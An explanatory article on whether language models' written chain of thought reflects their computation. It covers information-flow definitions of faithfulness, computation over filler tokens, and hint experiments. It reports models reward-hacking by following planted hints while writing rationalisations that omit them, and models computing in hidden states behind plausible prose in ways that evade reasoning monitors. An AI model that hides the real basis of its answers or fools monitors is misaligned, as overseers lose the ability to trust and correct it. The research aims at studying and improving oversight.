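# Chain-of-thought faithfulness: whether a language model's written reasoning reflects its computation, and how to make its answers depend on it

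## What would make a chain of thought faithful?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like a person working through a problem, and developers and users look to it to learn why a model answered as it did. It is useful for this only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. Faithfulness isn't guaranteed, because a model can reach an answer through one process and describe a different one.

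### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for two models that anyone can download. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers that each revise it in turn. The list at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. The larger of the two V4 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) has 61 layers, each of which takes in 7,168 numbers per token.

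*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two operations that revise the hidden state. Attention gives a weight to the hidden state at each earlier position and brings information from those states into the current one. A feed-forward network then transforms the result at that position alone. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token from these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model runs again to produce the next.

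Within one such run, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result computed in a late layer can get back to the early layers only through a token that the model writes and then reads. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes written reasoning as a form of working memory. But when the model writes its answer, it can attend to the original question as directly as to its own reasoning, so it may use the reasoning heavily, slightly or hardly at all.

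### Reasoning by prompting and by training

The practice spread after *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put a few worked examples in front of each new question. One test question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. After an example that gave only the answer, the model replied 27. After an example with its steps written out, it subtracted 20 from 23, added 6 and answered 9. With eight worked examples, Google's PaLM 540B set a new record on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

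Two control experiments suggest that the reasoning text itself helped the model answer correctly. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, or wrote its reasoning after the answer, it scored about as well as with no reasoning. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but said that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

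Developers now train models to reason at length. DeepSeek (2025) trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output marked off the reasoning from the answer, but not on what the reasoning contained. During training, the model came to write hundreds or thousands of tokens per problem, and its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

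Rewarding correct final answers favours any reasoning text that leads to them, whether or not it describes how the model got there. Korbak and colleagues still see an advantage over prompting an ordinary model, whose chain of thought is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. Training on final answers shapes the reasoning only indirectly, so the text may contain things, such as an intention to cheat, that would lower the model's reward if they appeared in the answer.

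### Faithfulness and plausibility

Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led to correct answers and found the logic sound in all but two. This tested the quality of the arguments, but not whether they described what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) had already made this distinction for explanations of language software in general, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and argue that the judge may be in the worst position when the explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

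They argue that people's approval of an explanation cannot establish that it is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need one. Helping users make better decisions does not establish this either. They imagine software that explains its answers by highlighting random content words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights than without them, but would learn nothing about how the software reached its answers.

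Jacovi and Goldberg also reject a yes-or-no standard. An explanation simplifies the process it describes and so loses information, which means every explanation would fail a strict test. They ask instead how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that reasoning text should state the key factors that shaped the answer, since stating every influence would mean transcribing the whole computation. They concede that nobody has settled which factors count as "key", so people can accept this standard and still disagree about many particular cases.

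### Two routes from prompt to answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, reduce the problem to the prompt P, the reasoning text C and the answer A. In the mediated path, P → C → A, the prompt shapes the reasoning and the reasoning shapes the answer. In the direct path, P → A, something in the prompt affects the answer without passing through the reasoning text. Jia and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful chain of thought.

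The first is **sufficiency**, which means the text alone is enough to determine the answer. In symbols, H(A|C) is low. This is the entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits, that remains about the answer A for someone who knows the reasoning text C. It is 0 if the text determines the answer and 2 if four options remain equally probable.

**Completeness** means that once you know the chain of thought C, also knowing the prompt P barely helps you predict the answer A. In other words, the conditional mutual information I(P;A|C) is near zero. It equals H(A|C) − H(A|P,C), the number of bits by which learning the prompt reduces the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the chain of thought.

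**Necessity** means that changing the written reasoning changes the answer. A finished transcript doesn't show what the model would have answered after different reasoning, so an experimenter has to intervene to test for necessity. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) explains how to do this easily by editing the reasoning and restarting the model from the edited version.

Four toy cases, each a question with four options, show how the properties come apart.

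| How the answer arises | Uncertainty after reading the text | Part of it that the prompt removes | Does editing the text change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text remarks that the question is hard, and the model picks at random | 2 bits | 0 bits | No |
| The model settles the answer from the prompt, then writes a text that argues for it and names it | 0 bits | 0 bits | No |
| The text narrows the options to two, and an unmentioned hint, equally likely to favour either, picks one | 1 bit | 1 bit | Yes |
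| The text argues for one option, but in 1 case out of 20 an unmentioned hint flips the answer to a particular alternative | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | Usually |

When the model guesses at random, its text is complete but neither sufficient nor necessary. When the answer is ready-made, the text is sufficient and complete but has no effect on the answer. When the text narrows the answer to two options, it is necessary but neither sufficient nor complete. In the last case, the text is close to sufficient and usually affects the answer, but the prompt accounts for all the remaining uncertainty.

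Jia and colleagues call the three properties logically independent, but a text that left no uncertainty would automatically be complete, because the prompt would have none left to remove. The last case is therefore possible only if "low" means more than zero. Independence also holds when sufficiency is measured as Jia and colleagues do, by giving the text to a separate model, because that model can confidently give one answer while the model that wrote the text gives another.

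In practice, a model can need its reasoning text to reach an answer and still leave out something that influenced that answer. Bürger and colleagues describe a diagnosis task in which a model must convert laboratory values into familiar units, which it can do only in writing, and then takes the patient's age into account without mentioning it. Their experiments on a difficult medical task included only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning text. The patient's sex still influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and this influence almost never appeared in the reasoning. They count the text as necessary if the model can't reach the answer without it, whereas Jia and colleagues examine what happens when the text changes.

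### A professor's wrong guess

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave DeepSeek-14B, a small reasoning model, a history question about Pope Urban II's discussion of Jerusalem. The model correctly chose (A), pilgrimages to religious centres. When they added to the prompt that a "Stanford professor" endorsed (C), the reconstruction of trade routes, the model switched to (C). Such an addition is called a hint, and the switch shows that this one changed the answer. Three invented versions of the reasoning text, each followed by the answer (C), illustrate what such text ought to contain.

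A faithful version might read: "Urban treats Jerusalem as a holy place, which points to (A). But a Stanford professor favours (C), and a specialist may know something that I don't. I'll go with (C)." This reasoning is poor, but it is faithful because it names the factor that decided the answer. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) explicitly allow a model to keep deferring to professors as long as it says so in its reasoning. They also require that the model not claim to rely on a hint that made no difference.

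A chain of thought can be accurate but incomplete. Suppose the model writes, "(B) and (D) don't fit the passage. Pilgrims and merchants both travelled to Jerusalem, so it is (A) or (C)," and it did eliminate two options in this way. The text describes that elimination but leaves out the choice between (A) and (C), which the professor's guess determines by the direct route.

In a rationalising version, the model writes, "Jerusalem lay near important trade routes. Urban wanted to reopen them to Christian merchants. The answer is (C)." The professor's guess has already determined the model's answer, and the model writes an argument for it. Researchers call this post-hoc rationalisation, although the argument comes before the answer in the text. If an experimenter replaced the argument about trade with one about pilgrims, the answer would still be (C).

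The wording of the last version doesn't prove that it is a rationalisation, because a model whose answer did depend on those sentences could have written them too. The hint may have led the model to write about trade, and the answer may then have followed from that text, so that editing the text would change the answer back to (A). In that case all three properties can hold, because the hint affected the answer only through the text, yet the reader never learns of the professor. The three properties, which Jia and colleagues say faithfulness requires, therefore do not guarantee it.

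Whether a chain of thought rationalises an answer or does the computing depends partly on the task. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, observe that on an easy question the text may have nothing to do with the real computation, while on a sufficiently hard one the model cannot succeed without it. Korbak and colleagues also allow for a middle case, in which a model could succeed without written reasoning but tends to reason in writing anyway.

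### Legibility and monitorability

Emmons and colleagues do not measure faithfulness because, they say, nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare the text with it. They instead measure properties such as legibility, which is how well a reader can understand the reasoning text. A confused chain of thought that explores wrong paths can still be perfectly legible. They separately score whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the same answer. A chain in a language the user cannot read can get full marks for including those steps and none for legibility.

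A chain of thought's monitorability is how well an observer can use it to predict some property of the model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task or whether a hint influenced its answer. Faithfulness is a relation between the text and the model's computation, but monitorability also depends on who is reading and what they are looking for. A better monitor can therefore improve monitorability without any change in the model.

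Current tests measure faithfulness and monitorability separately, at least in design. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests faithfulness by giving a predictor the model's reasoning and answer on one question and asking what the model will answer on a slightly altered one. The score is based on how much the reasoning improves the prediction. The paper tests monitorability by using an intervention to change the model's answer, then checking whether a monitor that reads only the reasoning can detect the influence. Both tests rely on the model's behaviour, so even the faithfulness score is indirect evidence about its computation.

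Li and colleagues found that a monitor failed for reasons that may not have involved unfaithful reasoning. A jury of three OpenAI models judged DeepSeek-14B's analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but it gave exactly the right verdict in only 42% of 59 cases. Always choosing the most common verdict would have scored 53%. In one case, the jury accepted a fluent account of a memory error that could not occur, although two human reviewers rejected it. The jury's mistake was about programming, and a more faithful chain of thought would not have corrected it.

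The professor hints gave the opposite result. A monitor correctly classified all 22 test cases, in half of which the hint had changed the answer. But the monitor also had the correct answers, and a simple rule that looked only at the model's final answer did just as well. So the perfect score is not evidence that the reasoning was faithful, or that the monitor needed to read it.

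## How much of a model's computation can written tokens carry?

Written reasoning must leave out most of a model's computation, because a token carries only a few bits of information, while the hidden state from which the model picks it takes up tens of thousands. One argument for expecting unfaithful reasoning starts from this gap, but an explanation can leave out most of a computation and still name what decided the answer.

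### Bits in a token and bits in a hidden state

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 200,000 can convey at most log₂(200,000), or about 17.6 bits. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) explains that this limit grows in proportion to length. With this vocabulary, n tokens can form at most 200,000ⁿ sequences, so they can convey at most about 17.6 × n bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each occupies 65,536 bits, about 3,700 times the limit for one token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) makes the same comparison for a smaller model, with about 15 bits for a token and 40,960 for a hidden state, and treats the gap as a reason to let models reason in hidden states instead of words. The gap is wider when every layer is counted. At 16 bits per number, the 61 layers of DeepSeek's larger V4 model, with 7,168 numbers each, would occupy about 7 million bits per token.

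These figures measure storage, and a model may use only a small part of it. A model computes each hidden state from the tokens up to that position, so the state can't have more possible values than there are possible inputs. After a prompt of 100 tokens, the state can carry at most 1,760 bits about that prompt. A prompt would need at least about 3,700 tokens to fill all 65,536 bits.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much information a model can get out of one list of numbers. They placed a list in front of a text and, without changing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, tuned the list until the model could reproduce the text from it. One list was enough for 1,568 tokens of a book, and it reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by about 4,900 bits. That is about 7% of the storage in the list, which holds 4,096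 numbers. They tuned each list for one particular text, which ordinary computation does not do.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimated the entropy of ordinary hidden states at each layer of a small Llama model as it read 262,144 passages (*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*). The entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. They infer that each layer can carry only a fixed amount of information and discards or distorts the rest.

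Readable text also carries less information per token than it could. The book passages above needed only about 3 bits per token, because the model could already predict much of what came next. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) calculates that the minimum memory for its benchmark, 110 to 281 bits, would fit in 7 to 17 tokens, but when the memory had one readable line per item, each item took about 20 tokens.

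None of this prevents a short text from accounting well for an answer. A choice among four options amounts to 2 bits. "The professor favours (C), so I'll answer (C)" takes fewer than 20 tokens, and if it is true, it names the factor that decided the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are sceptical of written reasoning as an explanation, but they ask only that it state the causally important factors and how they relate.

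### What passes from one position to the next

When a model generates a token, attention gives it access to earlier hidden states, so it can use anything its layers computed while processing the question or the reasoning, even if it isn't written down. The same word can have very different hidden states depending on what came before it.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless calls the tokens the "sole carrier of information" between one run of the model and the next, because running the model again on the same tokens would recreate the same hidden states. Software caches intermediate results from earlier positions to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from the tokens. This is true, but it doesn't help a human reader, who cannot run the model's computation on the tokens. By the end of the question, the model's hidden states may already encode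 its answer, while the reader sees only the question.

Hidden states pass results only to later layers, so a result computed in a late layer leaves few layers to build on it. Suppose a model with 61 layers computes an intermediate result in layer 50. Later positions can read the result only from layer 51 onwards, which leaves 11 layers. If the next step takes 30 layers, the model can't complete it in those 11. If the model writes the result down, the new token enters at the first layer, and all 61 layers can work with it.

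Writing a token also discards information. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes how the model reduces its final hidden state to one vocabulary entry, although the state may have supported several continuations. To avoid this loss, some experimental models feed the hidden state back in place of a token. Looped transformers, which repeat some of their layers, also gain extra computation steps without writing tokens.

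Levy and colleagues compare the written tokens to a program's saved state, which only has to contain what the next step needs. Their example is the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), each of which depends on all the earlier ones. For instance, 42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that computes one number per run needs the list so far, but calling that list an explanation wouldn't teach anyone the formula. The program could also compute two numbers per run and write down only the second.

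Something similar happens in trained models. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that removing tokens that held no intermediate result had little effect in multiplication and in problems that build up a table of sub-results. The later steps used the numbers, not most of the words around them. Reading such a chain is useful for learning which results the later steps had available, but it doesn't show how the model got from one number to the next.

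### Written steps as extra depth

The number of layers limits how many operations a model can perform one after another before it writes a token. In terms of complexity theory, a model that answers without writing out any reasoning first can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those solvable by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows, though their width can increase. Such circuits can perform many operations in parallel, which is enough for tasks such as counting, but theorists believe that they cannot follow an arbitrarily long series of updates in which each depends on the last.

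*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much computational power written steps add to a transformer for an input of n tokens.

| Written steps | What a model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, and still not whether a route connects two points in a one-way network |
| About n | Everything that a finite-state machine can, meaning a device that reads symbols one by one and updates one of a fixed number of states |
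| A power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a fixed-depth model that writes T steps can solve any problem that a logic circuit of size T can. A survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), still places essentially all known models without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

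These theorems concern what a model could do with ideal settings, which training may not find. The positive results in the table also assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design, while the negative ones rest on unproven conjectures about complexity. The theorems also don't require that a person can understand the written tokens the model uses in its computation.

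He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested the theory on small transformers. Their task amounts to following an object with 60 possible orientations through a series of rotations and naming the final orientation. Models that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were always right, even with 128 rotations. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced those written steps, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing. Among models trained to answer without writing, those with two layers could follow about 8 rotations, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110.

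A model need not write out computation that fits within its layers, and a good deal may fit. Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that 32 layers are enough to solve any finite-state problem on up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for about 440,000. The length grows this fast because a model can combine neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, instead of going through the symbols in order. Every four extra layers therefore double the length it can handle.

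Trained models do not always find such shortcuts. He and colleagues also tested a second set of 60 operations that has a fixed-depth solution, and their models without written steps got only a quarter of the longest sequences right. Finding out how much current models can do without writing therefore requires measurement.

A long derivation may take more steps than a model's layers can perform, so the model needs to write some of them down. Processing a professor's endorsement of (C) takes very few steps, and nothing in the architecture forces the model to write them down. This can explain why a model that needs its reasoning text still omits an influence on its answer, as in the diagnosis task of Bürger and colleagues.

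### Computing over meaningless tokens

Written tokens can also help a model when they mean nothing, though early experiments found no benefit. A row of dots did no better than answering directly in the experiments by Wei and colleagues, and Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from similar filler. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that these failures did not reflect a basic limit of transformers.

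Researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on a task called 3SUM. The model receives a list of short digit strings and must decide whether it contains three whose digits add up to a number ending in 0 at every position. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. Half of the training examples spelled out the sums of pairs before the answer, and the other half had dots instead. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, the model scored 100% with dots. A model that answered immediately scored 66%, close to guessing, despite making five times as many passes through the training data.

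A second task shifted the digits and revealed the shift only at the end of the input. The model had to undo the shift and count the pairs that summed to zero. It scored 94% with filler, 95% with written steps and 79% with neither.

Each dot gives the model another position at which to compute. The hidden state at one dot can hold the sum of one pair, and the next layer can search for a third string that completes it. The model can then check all the dots at once from the answer position. Pfau and colleagues confirmed that the dots held relevant results by removing some of them and retraining only the last attention layer, with the rest of the model frozen. Accuracy rose with the number of dots kept and reached 98% with 60% of them.

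Models had difficulty learning to use the dots. Models that saw only dots in training scored about 71% on longer lists, no better than without them. Written examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't help either, in eight runs out of nine. The model learned to use dots only from written examples whose steps could all happen in parallel. The theory predicts that filler is useless for computation that can't be done in parallel. The experimenter fixes the dots in advance, so they can't carry a result from a later layer back to the first. They allow more parallel computation but add no depth, which is why filler didn't help the models that were tracking rotations.

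Some larger models no longer need special training to benefit from filler. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open models, short systems of equations to solve without written reasoning. Adding filler between the question and the answer raised accuracy from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason, could produce the filler itself when told not to reason in words, and counting as filler raised its accuracy from 29% to 46%. A Qwen model of similar scale improved slightly on one task and not at all on another.

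Brauer and colleagues also decoded the hidden states. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same layer order as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. They conclude that computation with filler is more like one ordinary run stretched out than like step-by-step reasoning.

If dots can serve this purpose, ordinary sentences might too. A model could write a plausible paragraph about trade routes while using the hidden states at the same positions for an unrelated computation. Pfau and colleagues raised this possibility, but experiments with dots and counting don't show how often it happens with prose.

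### Why models rationalise instead of staying silent

Limited space can explain why a chain of thought leaves something out, but not why a model gives an invented reason instead. In the earlier example, the argument about Jerusalem's trade routes was longer than "I'm following the professor" would have been. The model could also have saved space by answering (C) with no argument. Invented reasons more likely come from how models compute and what they learn to write.

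Barez and colleagues emphasise that a model does many things at once, while text presents one step after another. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may simultaneously recall the answer, recognise a line of the multiplication table and calculate the quotient, but its text will typically present only one of these, perhaps as long division. A model may also still reach the answer when one route is removed. In another of their examples, a model gives 12 as the square root of 144 even after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning. The model didn't need that written step, even if the step described something it did.

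This explains why the text is selective, but it doesn't mean the text has to mislead. A sentence can report two causes, as in "I remembered this, and a quick calculation agrees." Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for parallel routes comes mainly from small models, although they expect the mismatch to persist in larger ones.

What models learn from people probably matters more. They first learn to write by predicting human text, in which people usually explain an answer by giving reasons why it is correct. Textbooks show the long division under a problem, but they don't describe a language model's hidden states. A model that recalls the quotient has still learned to write long division there. Similarly, a Claude model described carrying digits for a sum it had partly looked up. Human text contains few examples of a row of dots followed by the answer to a hard problem, which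 may be one reason small models had to be taught to use the dots.

Later training often doesn't correct this. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that already writes human-sounding arguments, and rewarding only the final answer doesn't discourage them. DeepSeek also rewarded R1-Zero for putting its reasoning in a marked section, so the model would have received less reward for omitting that section, even on questions it could answer directly.

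This account is an inference from how developers build and train models, and Barez and colleagues present their part of it as hypotheses. But it fits the fact that models write fluent arguments for answers they reached in some other way. A shortage of bits would not lead us to expect such arguments.

Compression rules out a full transcript of the computation, but it would force a chain of thought to be unfaithful in the sense used here only if the factors that decided the answer were too numerous to state. That could happen when a judgement rests on thousands of weak cues, such as a guess at who wrote an anonymous essay, though the model could still write that it was going by an overall impression. In other cases the model has room to state the deciding factors. A thousand tokens about Pope Urban II, for example, could mention the professor dozens of times. Compression still permits unfaithfulness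 in these cases, because the layers can do some of the computation without leaving a trace in the text. Training on human explanations and final answers then makes it likely that the model will write a conventional argument, whatever decided its answer.

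## Do models mention the hints that change their answers?

To measure how often models mention hints that change their answers, researchers plant a hint, such as a professor's guess, and look for it in the chain of thought. The results range from almost never to almost always, depending on the model, the kind of hint and the rule for what counts as a mention.

### How the test works

The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question without a hint, then asks it again with a hint that points to an option the model did not choose. The case counts if the model switches to the hinted option. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the reasoning from the second run and decides whether it mentions the hint. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) defines the score as the fraction of these switched answers whose explanations credit the hint.

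In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. When hints are added, the model changes 220 answers to the hinted option and mentions the hint in 60 of those cases. The raw mention rate is 60/220, or 27%.

Some of the 220 answers would have changed without the hint, because small changes in a prompt can change an answer and many models pick their tokens partly at random. Suppose another 40 answers changed to one of the two options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one. The hint didn't favour those options, so about 20 answers probably changed to each by chance. Subtracting 20 from 220 leaves about 200 answers that changed because of the hint, and the corrected rate is 60/200, or 30%.

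This correction assumes that random answer changes are spread evenly over the options, which is doubtful when the hint is correct. A model that got a question wrong may get it right on the second attempt without using the hint, and the test would count this as a hint that the model used but didn't mention. *CRoS* (2026) reduces the problem by using only wrong hints, on questions that the model answered correctly before. Its questions are also open-ended, so a random guess is unlikely to match the hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured the random changes directly. Models changed 1% to 5% of their answers without a hint's influence, so the researchers chose hints that changed more, typically 10% to 30%.

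The score counts only answers that the hint changed. It can rise because the model mentions more hints, or because hints it doesn't mention stop changing its answers. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* proves that software wrapped around a model can score 100% if the model always gives the same output for the same prompt and a second model correctly checks whether each explanation credits the hint.

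### From the first experiments to reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, which Barez and colleagues describe, Turpin's team reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as (B). The models often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, but the explanations never mentioned the ordering.

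Those models had not been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. Chua and Evans compared three models that had this training to ordinary models from the same developers. When a Stanford professor's opinion changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the opinion's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. Reasoning models from Google and Qwen did so 68% and 47% of the time, and the best ordinary model did so 13% of the time. To count, a model had to indicate that it would have answered differently without the opinion, not just repeat it.

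Models mentioned other hints less often. In one, black squares marked the correct options in a series of easy examples and a possibly wrong option in the real question. The reasoning models acknowledged following the squares between 17% and 35% of the time. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", every model changed some answers, but almost none attributed the change to the user's doubt.

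Chua and Evans suggest that training explains the difference between the two groups. Developers often train ordinary models with a reward model, a second model that scores the whole output, including the reasoning. The reward model has no information that a hint changed the answer, so it may treat deferring to a professor as a weak argument or an invention. Chua and Evans had no access to the developers' reward models, so they used GPT-4o as the scorer, and it strongly preferred reasoning that left the hint out. R1's main training rewarded correct final answers, so it put less pressure on the model to omit the hint.

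### Rewarding a model for following hints

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported lower rates for reasoning models. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 several kinds of correct and wrong hints, including a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in made-up metadata, and a message giving the answer and telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system. On average, Claude mentioned the hints that it used 25% of the time, and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

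The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Models also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions.

The researchers expected that training on difficult problems would make Claude rely more on its reasoning, and so mention hints more often. They rewarded an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for correct answers in mathematics and coding. The mention rate first rose by 63% of its starting value on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and by 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

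In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded the model for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The model learned this simple form of reward hacking and followed the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the test environments it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. In one example, the question asks what increases cancer risk and the hint points to fish. The model argues at length that fish increases the risk and never mentions the hint.

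Jia and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used reinforcement learning to train a model on problems with hints that were usually right. The model increasingly followed the hint even when the hint was wrong, while the rate at which it mentioned the hint stayed low and unstable. In both experiments, training rewarded the model for using the hint but not for mentioning it. Researchers have since trained models on pairs of prompts, one with a hint and one without, to make them mention the hint.

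Anthropic's researchers note that their questions were artificial, and easy enough that the models didn't need written reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) proposes treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad for memory and planning. On that view, a more relevant test would use hints that a model has to reason through in writing to use.

### Why the same model gets different rates

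*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports more favourable results for models that anyone can download. It tested 12 of them on 498 questions with six kinds of hints, all pointing to wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the 10,276 cases in which a worded hint had changed the answer, and found that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of this variation, as one model with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and another scored 81.0%.

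Young measured an acknowledgment rate of 74.8% for R1, nearly twice Anthropic's. He gives three likely reasons for the difference. His hints were more explicit, because he described the grading system in plain English while Anthropic used code. He may also have tested a different version of R1, and his judge may have counted more chains of thought as acknowledging the hint.

| Source of the rate for DeepSeek-R1 | Hints | What counted as a mention | Rate |
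|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Average over several kinds | The model mentions the hint | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | A professor's opinion | The model indicates that the hint changed its answer | 59% |
| Young, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Five kinds in words | The answer depends on the hint according to the text | 74.8% |
| Young, with a keyword search and three other judges | The same | A keyword matches, or most judges say that the answer depends on the hint | 94.8% |

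The last two rows come from the same chains of thought, so the entire 20-percentage-point difference comes from the judging. For professor hints, across all the models, the rate was 53.9% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and 97.3% with the other method. The keyword search accepts any text that refers to what the professor said or believes, even if the model then gives a different reason for its answer. A figure such as 39% is therefore not a general measurement of R1. Comparisons between models or hints are more reliable when they come from one study with one judge.

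In Young's study, the models acknowledged the unauthorised-access hint most often, at 79.4%, and the hint that they had chosen a certain answer in an earlier conversation least often, at 35.5%. Chance could account for a little of this gap. The earlier-answer hint changed only 650 of about 5,976 answers, while the unauthorised-access hint changed 3,232, and Young didn't subtract answers that would have switched to the hinted option by chance. If those made up 2% of all answers, the corrected rates would be about 82% for unauthorised access and 43% for the earlier answer, narrowing the gap from 44 percentage points to 39.

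Someone who reads only a model's final reply would miss most acknowledgements of the hint. By a rough keyword count, the models Young tested mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final replies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its replies. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) counted 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer, across 12 such models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning, and in 11.8% it didn't acknowledge the hint at all.

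### Newer models and hints from tools

Developers of the leading closed models now often show only a summary of the reasoning, so outsiders can't check what the full text mentions. Recent evidence about complete chains of thought comes mainly from open models. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2.

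Their prompts contained evidence of a person's preferences instead of a suggested answer. For example, a prompt might include evidence that someone is conservative, followed by a question about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The evidence was either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as when an assistant looks up someone's email. The model was either told the preference directly or had to infer it from material such as emails and browsing history.

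The judge checked whether the model said it had decided to tailor its answer to the preference. A model might write that the user is conservative and then argue the conservative side without connecting the two. That response would fail this test, although it would pass one that only required a mention of the preference.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from a message with identical wording. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All of them also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. The 11 models that took a separate reading test each identified the preferred side more than 80% of the time, so misreading doesn't seem to be the main reason. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between messages and tools by at most 7 percentage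 points.

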